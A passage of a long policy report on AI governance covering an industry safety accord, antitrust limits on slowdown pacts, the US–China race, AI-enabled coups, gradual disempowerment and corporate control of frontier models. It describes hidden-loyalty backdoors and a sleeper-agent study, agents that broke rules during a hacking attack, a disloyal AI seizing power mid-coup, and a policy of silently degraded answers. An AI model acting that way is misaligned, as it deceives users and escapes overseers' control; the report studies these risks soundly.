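2. An internal team that confirms the controls are working and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the rest.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no new legal requirement and mentions future laws only as something that may eventually make sense. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

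The four layers concern how a company checks its models, so a company could honour the accord fully while improving them as fast as it liked. Amodei wrote in November that the accord had advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. That overstates the similarity, since an auditor who visits once a year would apparently satisfy the third layer. The promises may still matter a little in law, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, for example by advertising audits they never held.

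### Who checks the companies

Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether Anthropic had waited 14 days. An embedded evaluator could check records of which model each research team used, compare the computing power used with the declared projects, and question the engineers. Without this kind of access, each company would have to trust what its rivals said, and the first to suspect a rival of cheating would have a reason to cheat too. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices.

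Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work inside banks. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) replies that banks accept these supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Dave Karpf, who studies the politics of technology, doubts that evaluators invited in by a company can do the same job. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level posts at around $400,000 a year. He expects evaluators who earn a fifth of that to apply for jobs at the company they are evaluating, and thinks the money to match Anthropic's salaries would probably come from people with a stake in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books. He also quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

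The point about authority was right in September, but Amodei's November proposal partly addresses it, since it would legally require access and let testers block a model. The point about pay still stands. A public agency could collect a fee from the companies and hire the evaluators itself, which is how the United States pays for much of its bank supervision. Even that would guarantee little, since American supervisors were working inside the large banks before the 2008 crash.

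Karpf objects more broadly to letting the industry design its own rules. He believes Amodei is sincere but notes that each proposal would help Anthropic, which already does much of the testing it wants to make compulsory for others. He adds that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone selling shares. Trent is harsher and calls "frontier" a word that "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat".

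This charge of regulatory capture fits some parts of the plan better than others. Start-ups far from the frontier would be exempt. A waiting period would slow the leader most, because a company that is catching up has no frontier-advancing model to withhold. Anthropic was the leader when Amodei proposed the waiting period. Licensed testing with a power to block is more worrying, because a challenger would face its full burden just as it began to threaten the established companies, whose experts would probably have helped write the tests.

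### The antitrust obstacle

If the companies agreed among themselves to slow down, they might break the law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to release better products more slowly looks very much like such an agreement. A good motive is unlikely to excuse it. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that cheap work would endanger the public. The Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

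There is some reason to worry about letting competitors discuss how fast to move, because they could slow safety work as easily as dangerous development. In 1969 the US government sued the large carmakers, accusing them of agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting fault.

According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Amodei wrote that companies would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate their pace, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. By 20 September, eight days after the first essay, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They alleged that the companies had agreed to slow AI, and based their complaint on the companies' public statements. They will have to prove there was an agreement, and under a 2007 Supreme Court decision it isn't enough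 to allege that rivals behaved alike. But successful plaintiffs in antitrust cases can collect three times their losses, so even a weak suit may make company lawyers cautious.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. Companies may also lobby the government together for a rule, and each may slow down on its own. The Defense Production Act, on which Biden based his reporting rule, lets a president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Trump's accord encourages the companies to meet, but his signature does not exempt them from the Sherman Act. The cleanest solution is a law that sets the limit itself, because obeying the same statute is not a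 conspiracy.

### The China argument

No American law would bind Chinese developers. According to The Next Web, the economist Christian Catalini responded to the July letter by asking why China would hold back just because American laboratories did. The argument behind this question has four steps:

1. The American lead is short.
2. A slowdown would use up much of it.
3. Chinese developers would carry on at their own speed.
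4. Losing the lead would be worse than the danger the slowdown avoids.

The first step is well supported. Parekh reports that Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. In July 2026, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, was briefly the best open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's index, and Moonshot then released Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model so far. Comparisons of public models can mislead because outsiders don't know what Chinese companies are holding back. The lead in computing power is probably safer than the lead in models. Anthropic considers computing power the most important ingredient and attributes the democracies' position largely to it.

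The second step depends largely on how long the slowdown lasts. If every American company matched Anthropic's six weeks, they would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead. The extra year or two that Amodei would like is at least as long as the whole lead, so his plan can't work through American restraint alone. He also wants to hold China back with tighter export controls on chips, and Mowshowitz backs three bills that Amodei supports for this purpose.

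The third step is less certain than it sounds. According to the Internet Governance Project, executives of Anthropic and OpenAI privately warned Washington in June and July that Chinese companies were closing the gap by "distilling" American models. A developer distills someone else's model by collecting large numbers of its answers and training its own model to imitate them. This costs much less than discovering the same methods independently, and American companies forbid it in their terms of use. People disagree about how much of China's progress it explains, since Chinese companies also have strong researchers and publish original methods.

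The dispute matters because a company that copies the leader slows down when the leader does. If distillation explains most of China's progress, an American slowdown would leave Chinese companies with less to copy, especially if American companies kept their newest models private in the meantime. If distillation explains little, Chinese companies could overtake American ones during a slowdown, but blocking distillation would not protect the American lead either. American executives who say that China is close only because it copies need to explain how it would race ahead if America slowed, if they claim that too.

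China also regulates AI, in some ways more strictly than the United States. Since August 2023, companies have had to register public chatbots with the internet regulator and pass a security assessment, which deals largely with political content. Since September 2025, they have also had to label AI-generated material. A government-backed safety framework from the same month discusses loss of control but is not binding, and the 2023 rules exempt research that a company does not offer to the public. The Chinese government therefore has practice in holding back releases and could probably slow its developers if it chose, though these rules don't show that it wants to.

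The fourth step concerns why it matters who leads in AI. Anthropic argues that whoever leads can shape the rules for everyone. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that China was the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI, and that it already ran "a high-tech surveillance state". Axios also quoted him as writing, "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me." *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises this reasoning, pointing out that Amodei's own list of dangers includes swarms of armed drones and a global dictatorship, which make a national contest over AI look unsafe.

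A six-month lead matters little if the other side gets the same abilities six months later, unless recursive self-improvement lets the leader pull away for good. But in that case AI would be changing faster than its developers could study it, and slowing down would matter most. People who want to win the race by any means and people who want to slow it down often both rely on this forecast of recursive self-improvement.

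The Internet Governance Project finds it incoherent to seek China's cooperation while denying it chips. The combination is awkward, but it has a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaty limiting nuclear missiles in 1972, while America and its allies kept up an embargo on advanced technology. But each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether it is training a stronger model or answering customers' questions, let alone whether its owner is observing a waiting period. An agreement on pace would need inspectors inside the buildings or monitoring built into the chips, and the American and Chinese governments have not agreed to either.

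### What governments have agreed so far

When China's leader, Xi Jinping, visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced steps towards a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents. A hotline would not slow AI development in either country, but it could prevent a disaster, because if an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, the break-in would look much like an attack. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported soon afterwards that Trump had turned down wider cooperation.

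On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) notes that the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

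Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked for a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The G20 is a promising forum because the United States and China are both members. So far the UN and British initiatives are only requests, and the Paris signatories face no penalty if they break their commitments.

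*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

### When slowing one country lowers the total risk

Without such an agreement, a country that slows its developers makes them safer but gives a rival a better chance of getting to the most powerful systems first. A simple model shows when the trade is worth making. Let p be the probability that American developers get there first at full speed, and q the lower probability if they slow down. Let a be the risk of catastrophe if they arrive first at full speed, and a′ the risk if they arrive first after slowing. Let b be the risk if China arrives first, including the harm its government might do with the technology. Slowing down lowers the total risk if

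q × (a − a′) > (p − q) × (b − a)

The left side is the safety gained when the Americans still win, and the right side is the extra danger from the cases in which they now lose. All the numbers in the table are invented, with p at 90%, a at 10% and a′ at 7%.

| | Chance that the US is still first (q) | Risk if China is first (b) | Total risk at full speed | Total risk after slowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
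| Short slowdown | 80% | 20% | 11% | 9.6% |
| Long slowdown | 50% | 20% | 11% | 13.5% |
| Long slowdown, China no more dangerous | 50% | 10% | 10% | 8.5% |

If China is no more dangerous than an American developer working at full speed, the right side is zero, and slowing down helps even when it means losing the lead. This would be roughly true if the main danger were loss of control, because an AI system that escapes threatens everyone, no matter who built it. Someone who mainly fears what the Chinese government would do with AI will choose a much higher b and accept only a short delay. Much of the disagreement over China is about the value of b, which nobody can measure.

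The other numbers depend partly on policy. Developers lower a′ if they spend the extra time on safety research, but gain nothing if they keep building stronger models under another name. Export controls and protection against theft keep q high. American developers can lower b by publishing safety methods for Chinese companies to use, provided the methods don't also make the models more capable. Although b is fixed in the model, an American slowdown could lower it further by making Chinese developers feel less rushed, or raise it by encouraging them to speed up.

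A delay of weeks or a few months across all the American developers could meet these conditions now. A delay of a year or two probably could not, unless China also slowed down or export controls first made the American lead much longer.

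## How control of AI could free governments or companies from accountability

Any government, not only China's, might use AI to do without the people whose cooperation it now needs, and so might a company that controlled enough of the technology. People who fear that China will be first to powerful AI partly fear what its government would do with it.

### People who can refuse

In March 1920 right-wing troops occupied Berlin and Germany's elected government fled. The plotters lasted less than a week. Civil servants ignored their orders, the central bank would not give them money, and workers across the country went on strike. Company executives also depend on other people's cooperation. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and Google decided not to renew it, though other companies took over the work.

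People's refusal to carry out orders is an unreliable check on power. When the Chinese government sent the army against protesters in Beijing in 1989, one general refused to lead his troops, and other officers led them instead. But leaders who expect refusal may never give the order, and the check probably works mostly in this invisible way. AI that could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers would weaken this check.

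Replacing people with copies of one AI model makes the problem worse, because the copies have had the same training and would probably all make the same choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coup needs 20 commanders to obey and each has a 90% chance of obeying, whatever the others do. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the commanders were 20 copies of a model that also has a 90% chance of obeying, the chance would be close to 90%. The gap would be smaller in a real coup, because commanders watch one another and a coup can survive a few refusals.

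### Three routes to a coup

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, illegally seize power in an established democracy. They describe three routes, each open to people in government and in companies.

One way to escape accountability is to replace people with AI that is openly loyal to a few leaders. A president could fill the army and the civil service with systems that obey the president, then give an order that people would have refused. This could look normal beforehand, since armies want weapons that obey their commanders. In a company, a chief executive could replace engineers and security staff with AI that answers only to the chief executive, leaving nobody to resign in protest or call a journalist. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train their systems not to help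 anyone seize power and to prohibit such use in their contracts. They also want governments to set rules for how officials may use AI.

Amodei suggests that a court or a legal review panel could hold an off switch for autonomous weapons, or that developers could train the weapons to respond to legitimate oversight. He would also ban the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the United States. Training a weapon to refuse unlawful orders is hard because it may have only minutes to assess an order and may depend on the commander for the facts. An off switch leaves the judgement to people, but they must learn of an unlawful order in time to stop the weapon.

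Someone could also give a model a hidden loyalty by training it to behave well in tests but serve a particular person when an opportunity came. A company's senior staff would be well placed to do this because they control the training, and if the company supplied the army, the army's AI would have the same loyalty. Officials could do it in a state-run project or press a supplier to do it for them. If AI then helped build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on to them.

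Building a secret loyalty into an AI model is already partly possible. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. But a date is a much simpler trigger than a political opportunity, and the researchers had planted the behaviour on purpose. Davidson and colleagues propose auditing models for secret loyalties. Auditors would need to see how a company trained its model, because ordinary tests would not reveal a well-hidden loyalty. Good internal security would also help by making it hard for one insider to alter a model unnoticed.

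The third route is exclusive access. A small group with much better AI than anyone else could use it to design weapons, plan strategy, persuade people and break into computers. Officials could reserve the best model for themselves on grounds of national security, and a company's leaders could keep one for internal use. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing frontier systems among several independent parties.

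That recommendation conflicts with some safety measures that others want. Anthropic had good reason to restrict Mythos in April 2026, but any company that withholds a dangerous model leaves its own staff and chosen partners with an ability that others lack. A power to block releases has the same side effect unless it also covers internal use. Embedded evaluators and reports on internal models would reduce the secrecy around these models, but not the advantage they give to people with access.

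Davidson and colleagues also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers. In the invented example, dividing the 20 posts among four independently built models, each 90% likely to obey an unlawful order, would lower the chance that all obey from 90% to 66%. If each model were trained to obey only 10% of the time, using four instead of one would lower the chance from 10% to 0.01%. Using several models helps most when each is likely to refuse. Real models would be less independent, because their developers use similar data and methods.

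### Losing influence without a coup

People could lose control even if nobody tried to take it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they can't function without human participation. Businesses need people as workers and customers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and pay for work has made up about 60% for more than a century. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, which has given even autocrats a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content.

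The argument then goes as follows:

1. AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most work.
2. Companies and governments that keep people in charge lose ground to those that don't.
3. Workers lose their income and their power to strike, and governments come to depend on taxing AI profits.
4. Leaders have less reason to care what people want, and people have fewer ways to make them care.
5. Losses in one area cause losses in another. For example, companies that have grown rich by replacing workers spend some of the money on influencing the law.

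In a mild version, people live comfortably but have little say. In the extreme version, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities. Neither version requires an AI system to disobey its owner, so making individual systems obedient would not be enough to prevent either outcome. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

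Their best evidence comes from states that live on oil revenue. These governments need little tax from their citizens, and many pay little attention to what citizens want. Norway is an exception, probably because it was a stable democracy before it found oil. Democracies might likewise survive AI replacing human workers if their institutions are strong when the change begins.

Retired people are another counterexample. They do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. But the officials who count their votes and the police who enforce court rulings are still people, so while the example shows that one group can keep its power without working, it doesn't show that everyone could.

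Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that the scenario leaves out politics. He objects that the scenario's feedback loops all make matters worse, while real societies also push back. People form movements, change their opinions and fight over new technology, often because of what they expect it to do. He thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause major upheaval before the technology itself does.

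Jedlička is right that the decline isn't inevitable. American states passed AI laws despite a federal campaign to stop them, and employees of competing companies signed a letter asking for the means to slow down. But resistance can fail, and Kulveit and colleagues do explain why it might. If their account of power is roughly right, resistance will work best early, while strikes can still close factories and ministries.

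### Facial recognition and protest in China

Most of this argument is about the future, but economists have studied data on one case in which a government used AI to control its people, through facial recognition in China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compares news reports of 9,267 episodes of local unrest from 2014 to 2020, including protests, demands and threats, with almost 3 million government purchasing contracts. About 28,000 of those contracts were between security agencies and facial-recognition companies.

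Beraja and colleagues first asked whether unrest led local police to buy the technology. When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it usually varied, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Something else, such as a factory closing, might have caused both. So they looked at changes in unrest that local weather helped explain, since a thunderstorm can keep protesters at home but gives the police no other obvious reason to buy software. This gave a larger estimate, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

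It was harder to tell whether the technology reduced unrest, because the police bought most of it where they expected trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at weather that usually favoured unrest, and found that it had less effect in places that already owned more facial recognition. An increase of one standard deviation in facial recognition weakened the weather's effect by about a quarter, and a similar increase in facial recognition and high-resolution cameras together weakened it by about half. Cameras alone made no difference. Neither did facial recognition bought by public bodies such as schools and hospitals, so the result probably doesn't just reflect calmer streets in modern, well-run places.

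A year after buying the technology, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new ones worked at desks. This is the closest the study comes to showing that AI can reduce a government's need for people who might refuse orders.

The companies also gained. Within two years of winning their first security contract in an area with recent unrest, they had produced about 10 more software products (49% more) than they otherwise would have, many of them for ordinary commercial customers. They also became about three times as likely to start exporting, though few had exported before. Beraja and colleagues conclude that autocracy and AI innovation can strengthen each other, contrary to the common view that autocrats stifle new technology.

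The evidence that unrest leads to purchases is stronger than the evidence that purchases suppress unrest. Police departments chose how much to buy, and the effect on unrest is only marginally significant in some versions of the analysis. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI. In November 2022, after the period they studied, people protested against Covid restrictions in many Chinese cities despite the cameras, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

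The findings apply only partly to frontier models. They show that AI doesn't have to be very capable to be useful to an autocrat. But facial recognition only identifies people, and officers still have to arrest them. A frontier model could also read private messages, summarise a person's life from scattered records, or do an official's paperwork, and the study can't show how much that would add. The finding on innovation probably applies less well. Police footage is unusually good for training facial recognition, while frontier developers rely much more on text and computer code. Beraja and colleagues also couldn't tell whether progress in facial recognition slowed progress in other kinds of AI.

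### State and corporate control compared

The table compares the usual position in a democracy, with autocracies mentioned where they differ most.

| | State control | Corporate control |
|---|---|---|
| Power to coerce | Police, prisons and an army | No lawful force of its own, but can cut off a service, dismiss staff or outspend critics |
| Legitimacy | A mandate from voters, which autocracies lack | Property rights and customers' choices, but no public mandate |
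| Ability of people to leave | They must emigrate, which is costly and sometimes illegal | They can switch supplier, unless there are few good ones or an employer chooses for them |
| Elections and courts | Voters can remove leaders and judges can overrule them, unless the leaders have weakened both | Only shareholders vote, but courts can enforce laws and contracts |
| Secrecy | Officials can classify information and prosecute people who leak it | Trade secrets and confidentiality agreements, which a government can override |
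| Incentives | Security, re-election and staying in power | Profit, growth and beating rivals |
| Speed of correction | Days for an urgent court order, years for an election, decades for some autocracies | Days if customers or staff revolt, years for a lawsuit or a new law |

A badly run company is usually less dangerous than a badly run government because it is easier to escape and has no prisons. But many of the checks on companies come from the state. Courts enforce contracts, regulators demand documents, and police stop a company from hiring its own army. If the state is weak or unwilling to act, most of the right-hand column is too optimistic.

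A democratic government has a better claim than any company to decide how a society uses AI, but it also has more power to abolish the democratic checks that give it that claim. Whether a government obeys its courts probably matters more than whether the state or companies control AI.

### When governments and companies strengthen each other

Treating the state and the companies as opponents misses the cases in which they work together. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, sort their dealings into four modes, with a case for each:

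- A company weakens a state. Russian operatives used Facebook to interfere in the 2016 American election. In Russia, Meta's platforms carried news and dissent that the authorities wanted to suppress, until the government banned Facebook and Instagram in 2022.
- A state weakens companies. The European Union makes the largest platforms assess their risks and undergo outside audits, and can fine them up to 6% of annual turnover.
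- A company strengthens a state. DeepSeek's models censor subjects such as the Tiananmen Square killings, and Chinese agencies use them in public services and surveillance.
- A state strengthens companies. The Trump administration repealed Biden's AI order and promoted Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to invest up to $500 billion in data centres.

State and corporate power merge when the last two modes operate together. In China, for example, the police became better at controlling unrest while facial-recognition companies gained income, data and new products. This doesn't require a conspiracy, because each side benefits.

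State and corporate power are more dangerous combined than separate because governments and companies otherwise restrain each other. A company can refuse a government's terms, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon, and a government can regulate a company. When each depends on the other, neither has much reason to object to what the other does.

Amodei, like Singh and Reuel, mentions the East India Company, a British trading firm that came to have its own army and collect taxes in India. Parliament began to regulate it seriously in 1773 but did not take over its government of India until 1858. Parliament was slow to act partly because the company lent money to the government and many MPs owned its shares.

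The framework describes these relationships but does not measure how much power either side gains. Singh and Reuel acknowledge that the effect on each side's power can change over time. A government that relies on a company's surveillance system may be stronger at first and later find that it cannot govern without the company.

### How much capability the argument assumes

These dangers depend on very different levels of AI capability. Governments can already use AI to watch people. Gradual disempowerment requires AI that does most work better and more cheaply than people, including cheap, capable robots for physical jobs. A coup through exclusive access to advanced AI requires a large lead in abilities such as hacking and strategy. Replacing an army requires machines that can hold a city, which no government has yet.

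A coup might not need a whole army, though. Small forces have taken power before by seizing a few buildings and persuading everyone else not to intervene. AI that could disrupt communications and run essential offices might let a small force succeed with less help, well before robots could replace most soldiers.

The plotters would also have to trust their AI. Some of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face refused to take part, and many others broke rules without being told to, so neither kind would be a reliable accomplice. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's post of *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone using AI to seize power could not easily use people to keep the AI under control, and that an attempted coup would therefore give a disloyal AI system an excellent chance to take power for itself. If so, audits for hidden loyalties protect against loss of control as well as against ambitious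 people.

### Whether rivals would check one another

Exclusive access is hard to keep while several companies have models of similar ability. If one company's leaders used AI to attack the government's computers, the government could use a competitor's model to find the intruders and repair the damage. The leading American developers are usually only a few months apart, which makes a coup by one of them unlikely at present. If recursive self-improvement let one company pull far ahead, its rivals' models would no longer offer much protection.

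Rivalry between companies does less to restrain their own government. Even a company with an excellent model has no soldiers, and a government can give orders to every developer in its territory. Foreign rivals don't help much either. The United States and the Soviet Union held each other back for 40 years, but that did not give Soviet citizens a free press. People depend mainly on courts, legislatures and officials at home to restrain their own government, so those institutions most need their own AI and the staff to use it.

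In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, adding competing teams usually makes a disaster more likely. A country that wants several strong developers to check one another therefore has even more reason to set common safety rules for them.

### Whether spreading AI widely makes misuse more likely

Giving powerful AI to more people could make power less concentrated, but it could also remove a check on terrorists and criminals. They too need helpers, such as a chemist to make a poison, who might refuse or inform on them. AI could replace those helpers, just as it could replace the soldiers a president relies on. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, warn that one motivated person with AI might do what once took a team of experts.

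The danger of spreading a model depends on what it can do and who receives it. An open-weight model is available to every citizen, but also to every attacker, who can remove its safeguards. Giving access only to a legislature, the courts and several competing companies adds far fewer potential attackers, but it also protects the public less, since a few institutions can collude. Governments can spread oversight more widely than access to the model. For example, a parliamentary committee could read records of what officials ask an AI system to do without having the system itself.

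Amodei offers another compromise, in which anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government would have a right to AI at least as capable as the AI used against them. This right would be cheap and nearly harmless to grant in a tax dispute, but much harder to grant to a suspected hacker whom the government was investigating with a model like Mythos.

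## The power companies already hold over frontier AI

In April 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public and chose which organisations could use it. The model could find unknown flaws in software and work out how to exploit them. No law governed this decision, and the company could have sold the model to anyone. AI companies make many decisions like this, with large public consequences, because nobody else is responsible for making them.

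### Who got Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners for the programme of that name: the cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom, Apple, the bank JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, and three suppliers of network and security products, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. According to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, the company later invited about 150 more. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software.

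The argument for this arrangement is that it gave defenders a head start. When the maintainers of a widely used program repair a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people who never had access to Mythos. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April, attackers and defenders would have started looking for flaws on the same day, and an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw. Anthropic says in its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) that defenders using Claude have found more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. This figure counts discoveries, not repairs, but it suggests how many flaws an attacker could have found.

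Mythos Preview is useful for more than hacking. Anthropic attributes its skill at finding flaws to a general ability to understand and change complex software. The model also scored 97.6% on the 2026 US mathematical olympiad, against 42.3% for the two-month-old Claude Opus 4.6, according to WaveSpeed, a company that sells access to AI models. Anthropic gave its partners access for security work, but a partner that used the model for anything else would have an advantage over competitors that could not buy access.

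Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, warns in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that the industry is moving towards a "permissioned frontier", where researchers and businesses depend on the consent of a few private companies. He does not dismiss the dangers of cyberattacks and biological weapons. His main example is a different Anthropic policy, under which Claude could silently give worse answers to people who seemed to be using it to train competing AI systems. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski objects less to the decision itself than to the company having "assumed the decision was theirs to make".

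That example supports his argument better than Mythos does. Withholding Mythos protected other people from attack, while the degraded answers mainly protected Anthropic's business. A researcher given degraded answers by mistake might also have published false results without knowing why.

Konwinski proposes a research commons, funded by governments, philanthropists and companies, where scientists could work with frontier-scale computing power without joining a private laboratory. He concedes that it would not match the largest developers' budgets. It would also have to decide who could use a model like Mythos. But its funders could require it to publish its criteria and hear appeals, which Anthropic has no duty to do.

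### What outsiders learn about internal models

Anthropic published a 244-page model card for Mythos Preview, describing the model's abilities and safety tests. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the company's first model card for a model it was not selling. The olympiad scores are therefore a rare public measure of how far a company's private model can be ahead of its best public one.

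Companies usually have to disclose much less about models they use only internally. The risk summaries that California requires go to the state, not to the public.

OpenAI has two sets of safety rules, and the stricter set is harder to enforce. Its Preparedness Framework covers models in internal use, while its Frontier Governance Framework mostly covers released ones. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's recent restructuring, points out that California can penalise the company for breaking the second framework, which the campaign calls a "watered-down version" of the first.

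The attack on Hugging Face shows why this secrecy matters. On 27 June, Not For Private Gain reports, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the hacking exam but advised that stopping the exam "was not required". Nobody outside the company could question that judgement because they didn't know it was being made. Secrecy also puts the public at a disadvantage in writing laws. A legislator who tries the best public chatbot may be judging AI by a model that its developer's engineers have stopped using.

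### How few companies are at the frontier

Three American companies make the leading public models, and joining them would be very expensive. Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the quarter before. It has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, about 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so it is counting on growing very fast. In November it sold shares to the public and to some of its suppliers, and it expected to keep about $117 billion of the proceeds, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

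Exact market shares are hard to work out because OpenAI doesn't publish full accounts and Google reports its AI income together with income from other products. The close ties between the leading companies are easier to see. Google competes with Anthropic, supplies it with computing power, owns part of it and was one of the first partners to receive Mythos. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with equipment, bought about $1 billion of its shares in November and has offered to lend it money to pay its bills. Those loans could reach $42 billion at 9% interest, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

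These investors have little formal say. Anthropic's business partners mostly hold non-voting shares, according to the *Form S-1* (2026) it filed before the share sale. But Rijo found that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which would give Anthropic a reason not to hold back a profitable model. The share sale has reduced this pressure. Google bought about $10 billion of shares, and Zinner calculates that only $10 billion of the conditional funding remains.

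### Open-weight models as a counterweight

In July 2026, as people in Washington discussed banning open-weight models, Nvidia's Jensen Huang published a letter urging the government not to restrict them. More than 100 companies signed, including Google, IBM and Microsoft, but Anthropic did not, according to the Internet Governance Project.

Open weights address much of Konwinski's complaint. A business that runs its own copy of a model doesn't need the developer's permission to keep using it, and the developer cannot secretly make the answers worse. Researchers can inspect the model's internals. Cheap open models also limit what other developers can charge. Businesses adopted Zhipu's GLM-5.2 partly because of its low price.

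Users of open-weight models would still depend on others for computing power. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Even at one byte each, they take up 744 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Most users would have to rent machines, often from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Open weights take power from developers but not from the big cloud companies, some of which also develop models. Nvidia sells chips to all of these companies, so it gains whichever of them succeeds.

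The safety objection to open models is that users can remove their safeguards and nobody can recall them. If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos Preview, defenders would have had no head start. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University asks whether Anthropic and OpenAI will weaken their own guardrails to keep customers who can turn to Chinese open models that answer any question.

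An open model some months behind the leading models is good enough for most businesses and much research, and the delay gives defenders time to prepare for what it can do. But because it lags behind, it offers little protection against a company that secretly misuses a much stronger model.

### Who can overrule Anthropic's management

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must consider the public as well as the shareholders. This protects directors who give up profit for safety, but the public can't force them to do so, so both companies have added another body to oversee the directors.

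At Anthropic this is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has places for five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic said in 2023 that its board had chosen the first trustees, who would then elect their successors. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists four current members, including Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve. The Trust can appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The seven founders control the other three seats and can outvote ordinary shareholders on general matters, because they jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on those matters.

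The Trust's majority on the board is not guaranteed. For one of its four seats, a committee of the board can reject the Trust's choice and let Anthropic's employees decide. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Daniela Amodei, the company's president and a founder, sits on that committee. If the employees sided with the committee, the Trust would be sure of only three of the seven seats. Mowshowitz probably means this when he writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

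Vacancies also affect who controls the board. In October 2026 one of the Trust's four board seats was empty, which left the board split three to three. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have broken a tie under the rules then in force.

The Trust also does not approve each new model. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The board and the Trust must both agree only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI creates much the same risk anyway. An extra check is sensible there because any developer in a race can make this argument. In other cases, the Trust's main recourse is to replace directors, which is slow and drastic.

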